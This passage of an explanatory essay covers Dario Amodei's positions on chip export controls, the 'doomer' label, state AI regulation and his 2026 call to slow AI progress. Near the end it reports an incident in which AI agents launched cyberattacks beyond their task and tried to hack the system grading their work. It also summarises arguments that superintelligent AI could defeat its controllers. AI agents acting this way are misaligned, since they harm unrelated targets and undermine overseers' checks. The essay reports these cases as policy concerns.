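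Theft would do the same more quickly. Amodei said that running a stolen model was not that difficult, though using it to develop the next one would be. He called keeping the strongest models from foreign governments for two years "quite challenging". A secret training method worth $100 million might be only a few lines of code. In addition to chip controls, he wanted the US government to help protect AI companies.

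### China's own chips

Nvidia's main argument is that every chip it cannot sell in China creates a customer for Huawei, the leading Chinese producer. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Amodei largely accepted this for the long term. In March 2025 he put Nvidia about four years ahead of Huawei and expected the gap to close over 10 or 20 years. He even said the controls might stimulate Chinese chipmaking. But he thought the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest, which made a horizon of 10 to 15 years "almost irrelevant". The US also restricts sales of the machines that make chips, which should slow Huawei down.

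The disagreement is therefore mostly about when powerful AI will arrive. If it comes in 2027, a four-year lead in chips is enough. If it comes in 2040, the controls will have given Chinese chipmakers 15 years with little foreign competition at home, and the US may have lost its lead.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, sorted the world into three tiers with different access to US chips. Froman also worried that countries outside the top tier might buy from China instead, and that China could end up running AI infrastructure for much of the world. Amodei, who supported the rule, answered that middle-tier countries could have very large numbers of US chips if the companies hosting them guaranteed that they weren't fronts for China. He added that Chinese chips were a poor substitute.

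### An arms race, or a margin for safety

Amodei had warned for years about companies and countries racing to build AI, so Schneider asked how he could favour a policy meant to win such a race. He replied that an even race would be the most dangerous kind. Neither side could slow down without falling behind, and opponents of any American safety law could say that it would let China jump ahead, which he thought would be true. With a two-year lead, the US could spend perhaps six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. It could gain that lead by going faster or by holding China back, but going faster would leave less time to be careful.

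In July he told Kantrowitz that if models became much more powerful while the methods for controlling them stayed the same, he would say that everyone should stop building them, "even China". He doubted that China would listen, which was one reason he considered export controls "a better measure", according to The Singju Post.

The objection is that China has no reason to see an American lead as a safety margin. Amodei had written that the lead might become permanent, which gives China a strong reason to build faster and steal more. Keeping chips from China may also make a conflict over Taiwan slightly more attractive to it. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said the most likely thing to halt AI progress was a war over the "small disputed territory" that makes the chips. China has less to lose from such a halt if it can't buy the chips anyway.

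He thought the two countries would race whatever the US did, because no law binds them both. He supported talks but expected only narrow agreements, for example on AI systems that act against human interests. Strong evidence of imminent danger could change that, and he told people who wanted a pause that their "number one task" was to find it. This is a fair account of the obstacles to a treaty, but it doesn't rule out that chip controls make the race worse. The two uses he had for a lead also compete, because if the US uses six months of its lead for safety work, it isn't using that time to make the lead last.

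404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described Amodei as offering a choice between all-powerful American-owned AI and all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. Schneider raised the moral problem more gently, pointing out that one-sixth of humanity lives in China and that *Machines of Loving Grace* had promised benefits for everyone. Amodei answered that American companies could run the models themselves and sell access to Chinese users for work on cancer drugs or energy, while blocking requests about hydrogen bombs or nuclear submarines. In the long run he wanted international rules for AI, which he hoped the US would negotiate from a position of strength.

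Selling access would share many of the benefits, but the US could withdraw that access at any time. The line between civilian and military uses is also less clear than Amodei's examples suggest. He himself counted China's industrial base among its military advantages, and cheaper energy would strengthen that base.

### US policy from April 2025 to November 2026

Amodei had urged Washington to ban the H20, and in April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the chip to China. But in May it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also reversed the H20 decision three months after making it, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

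In January 2026 the government went further and began reviewing H200 sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 has about the same computing power as the H100, which had been barred from sale to China from the start. Nvidia routed the chips through the US so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

By 11 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties. Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell more than 3.4 million, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approved number is more than 17 times DeepSeek's reported stock and close to the million that Amodei thought smugglers would struggle to deliver. The US government's own licensing was the greatest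 threat to his plan in 2026. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

Few of these chips arrived, partly because of China's own restrictions. In July the same official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries came in August and that buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Amodei had not expected Beijing to help keep American chips out of China. Beijing's restrictions also weaken Nvidia's argument, since selling more chips does little to keep Chinese customers if their government wants them to buy domestic ones.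 Defenders of Nvidia can reply that years of American controls led China to favor domestic chips.

Amodei maintained this position in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he argued against selling China chips or the tools to make them. He repeated his support for export controls on Patel's podcast in February 2026, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

Policy moved back towards Amodei's position in November, after Huang resigned over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. On 16 November, BIS released a rule that BIS (2026) attributed to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. They also need one for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government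 sees a high risk of diversion to China. The rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, which Amodei had credited almost two years earlier with limiting the same kind of renting.

Nvidia said the next day that it had decided to stop selling H200s in China, and it has stopped shipments that the government had already approved. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further limits on older chips were needed, so the US could still license such sales.

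Sales are a poor measure of how far behind China's chips are. James found that domestic chips had already taken over the Chinese market, and Chinese experts said in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) that American pressure could speed up the shift. But the applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies still wanted a product that first reached customers in 2024. Chinese chipmakers evidently could not yet match its quality, or could not make enough chips.

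## What Amodei rejects in the word "doomer"

People who disputed Amodei's warnings about jobs and chips often called him a doomer, and on *Big Technology* he explained why he hated the word. Kantrowitz had asked about Amodei's father, who died in 2006 after a long illness. The death helped persuade Amodei to switch from physics to biology. He said the cure rate for the disease rose from 50 percent to roughly 95 percent in the three or four years after his father died.

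"I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Amodei said, according to The Singju Post. He was also angry when people added that he wanted to slow things down, because his father might have lived if the cure had come a few years sooner. He didn't think the people cheering for acceleration on Twitter cared much about what AI could do for anyone. He said their brains were "full of adrenaline" and that they "completely lack any moral credibility" when they call him a doomer.

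The story is good evidence that Amodei understands the harm delay can do. Of every 100 patients with his father's disease, 45 who would have died under the old treatment survive under the new one. But it doesn't follow that slowing AI down is wrong, and someone who badly wants the cures can still want to slow down. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Even if AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points.

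### Three meanings of the word

People call someone a "doomer" for thinking nobody can make advanced AI safe, for thinking catastrophe is fairly likely, or for wanting to slow AI down. These views often go together, but a person can hold one without the others.

Amodei rejects the claim that anyone can "logically prove" there is no way to make AI safe. He told Kantrowitz that real doomers exist, and that he had looked at their arguments and found them "a bunch of gobbledygook". He accepted that AI might endanger humanity as a whole. He said Anthropic had got better at controlling its models with each release, though he conceded that bad behaviour could still emerge.

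In *The Adolescence of Technology*, six months later, he also used "doomerism" for a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He complained that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top on social media in 2023 and 2024, and that they provoked a backlash by demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* noted that he also criticised people who dismiss the risks.

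At an Axios event in Washington on 17 September 2025, VandeHei asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That June, Axios had put his range at 10 to 25 percent.

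Other people's estimates are hard to compare with his because they cover different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained that some refer to extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The table also draws on Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

| Person | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
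| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", not further defined |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, founder of SpaceX | Up to 20% | AI destroys the world |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Less likely than a nuclear holocaust | "Doom", not further defined |

Amodei's 25 percent might include a lasting dictatorship or an engineered epidemic that most people survive, so he isn't necessarily more worried about extinction than Hinton. His two figures also add up to 100 percent, which leaves no probability for a mixed result like the one he described in May, with cancer cured and a fifth of people out of work.

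He objects to treating such numbers as the odds of a gamble. On *Big Technology* he called AI development a "multi-step game", in which a developer tests each model harder than the last and can change course. In November 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that people's choices change the size of the risk, so it is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice".

He is right about that, but a forecast of 25 percent presumably already allows for the choices he expects people to make. A large risk can also be hard to notice when it is spread over many steps. If ten generations of models each carried a 2.8 percent chance of disaster, every release would look fairly safe, but the total chance of disaster would be about 25 percent. Going step by step lowers the risk only if developers can learn something from early models about what later ones will do, and act on it.

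In 2025, Amodei supported slowing AI down only under certain conditions, so the people who said he wanted to slow it down were wrong about him. He told Kantrowitz he would "definitely be advocating for us to slow down a lot" if models got a few years ahead and developers still had only that year's techniques for aligning and steering them. He hoped it wouldn't come to that, and said he was warning about the risks "so that we don't have to slow down".

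### The accusation that he wants control

*Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) quotes three beliefs that Huang attributed to Amodei: that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. Huang said that safe development happens in the open, not "in a dark room".

Nvidia implied a commercial motive that August when it spoke of "regulatory capture". David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made a broader version of the charge in October 2025, after Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was using fear-mongering as a strategy for regulatory capture, and blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

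When Kantrowitz put Huang's accusation to him, Amodei called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Huang had not cited any statement by Amodei that only Anthropic should build AI. Anthropic told Fortune that Amodei had asked for a national transparency standard that would also apply to Anthropic.

Amodei's longer answer was the "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and encourages the others to copy it. The alternative is a race to the bottom, in which companies release products as fast as possible and everyone loses, no matter who wins. His main example was Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which sets out its AI Safety Levels. After Anthropic published the first such policy, staff at other companies who wanted something similar could point to it when arguing with their bosses.

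Hiring adds to the pressure. Amodei asks new recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote in November 2026 that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) liked the idea but objected that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may get a false impression of what attracts people.

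Mowshowitz's larger objection was that Anthropic is running two races at once and draws its competitors into both. Amodei admits the tension, writing that the race to the top works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Huang was therefore wrong to say that Amodei wants Anthropic to be alone, though Amodei's strategy does give the company a reason to lead.

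### The ban on state laws

The dispute over state regulation is a better test of the capture charge, because it concerns rules that Anthropic would have to obey. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years without passing a federal law to replace theirs. Amodei argued against the ban in The New York Times in June, and on 1 July the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Four weeks later, still angry, he told Kantrowitz that people "sitting on $20 trillion of capital" had dollar signs in their eyes, and that their position was as "morally unserious" as the doomers'.

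The ban would have freed Anthropic from state rules too, so opposing it would be odd if the company only wanted to protect its profits. Sacks's defenders can reply that start-ups can't afford the compliance lawyers that a large company can. But the transparency rules Anthropic proposed that July exempted smaller developers, which answers much of this objection.

Anthropic's record became more mixed in 2026. In June the company asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already proposed in the House. He thought the draft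 might make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that Anthropic's business interests had won.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because the ideas were too new to put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that a company circulating a bill is showing lawmakers what it will settle for. Anthropic said it would revise the text, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

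In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from being sued. The October draft is the best evidence that commercial interests shape Anthropic's lobbying. But the company's critics in October thought it was asking for too little regulation, whereas Sacks had accused it of wanting too much.

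### Objections from people who are more worried

Amodei's other critics think he takes the danger too lightly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and so can't choose the goals the systems end up with. In their view, a system far smarter than people would pursue its own goals, and humanity would not survive. They also think developers would get no second attempt if the first failed.

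Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about AI built with anything like present methods. They think safe superintelligence is possible in principle, so they are not offering the logical proof of impossibility that Amodei ridiculed. Yampolskiy, who has argued that people cannot control superintelligent AI at all, is closer to Amodei's description.

Amodei gave a more careful reply in January 2026, arguing that such predictions rest on a hidden assumption that AI will single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal, while real models behave in more varied ways. In a LessWrong discussion, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a reader objected that this was "a carefully argued conclusion" and not an assumption. Much of the dispute is about whether much stronger models will behave like today's. If they will, Anthropic's growing control over its models is encouraging. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect that control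 to fail once a model is clever enough to defeat its controllers, and no test on a weaker model can rule that out.

Other people ask why someone so worried is building the technology. Kantrowitz wondered whether Amodei's wish to have an impact made him underrate the chance that nobody could control AI. Amodei replied that he saw no evidence that control was impossible. Earlier in the interview, he had said that it is very hard to work on AI safety separately from capability. He and his colleagues at OpenAI had scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which hadn't worked on the smaller GPT-1. This is a real reason to build strong models, but GPT-3 also helped start the commercial race that now worries him.

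He also said that if one company slowed down, the other companies and America's adversaries would carry on. This is plainly true of a company in the middle of the field, because the best model in the world would be just as good without it. It is less true of the leader, because if the leader stops, the frontier stays where it is until the next company catches up. The world then gains roughly as much time as the leader was ahead.

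In July 2025 Amodei could describe Anthropic as a $60 billion company facing trillions of dollars in capital. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026, which made the argument weaker.

Every developer can also make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody slows down even when most would like to, which is a reason to seek an agreement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but repeated that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped.

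### The call for a slowdown in 2026

Amodei dropped the condition on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He began the essay with his father's death, which he had also used fourteen months earlier to explain his anger at people who said he wanted to slow things down.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading their work. Some sacrificed themselves for the group. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a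 similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He added that less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

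Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk endorsed the essay. China's state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026). These first reactions fit Amodei's long-standing prediction that American companies might cooperate more readily than China. However, endorsing an essay requires very little, and Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself at all.

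There is a good case that Amodei was keeping his word. He had said in advance what would make him ask for a slowdown, and in September he cited new events as his reasons. He said he had opposed earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had also told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that the US should use part of its lead over China to work on safety.

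Still, the condition was not literally met. Amodei had spoken of using 2025's techniques to control models a few years away, and only about fourteen months had passed. He claimed only that safety research needed more time to catch up, not that it had stalled since.

The January essay is the best evidence that Amodei's view changed. In it he called the idea of stopping AI, "or even substantially slowing" it, "fundamentally untenable", because the recipe for powerful AI was too simple and authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped. He thought democracies could slow down only slightly, if chip controls gave them time to spare. In September he wrote that over the last few months he had "become convinced" of the need to slow down. His reasons for wanting a slowdown are much the same as in 2025, but he is now considerably more hopeful that one can work.

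He has also softened his opposition to a complete pause. On 30 November, in the second essay, he still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Six days later he wrote on X that the US should not pause alone, but the world should try for a pause that included China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two.

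Anthropic's own steps are much smaller. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had postponed a training run. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees into safety, alignment and monitoring. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before a new model can help develop its successor, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a new generation arrived every three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 15 percent, and a 90-day wait would double it. It would take nearly nine six-week delays to gain one extra year.
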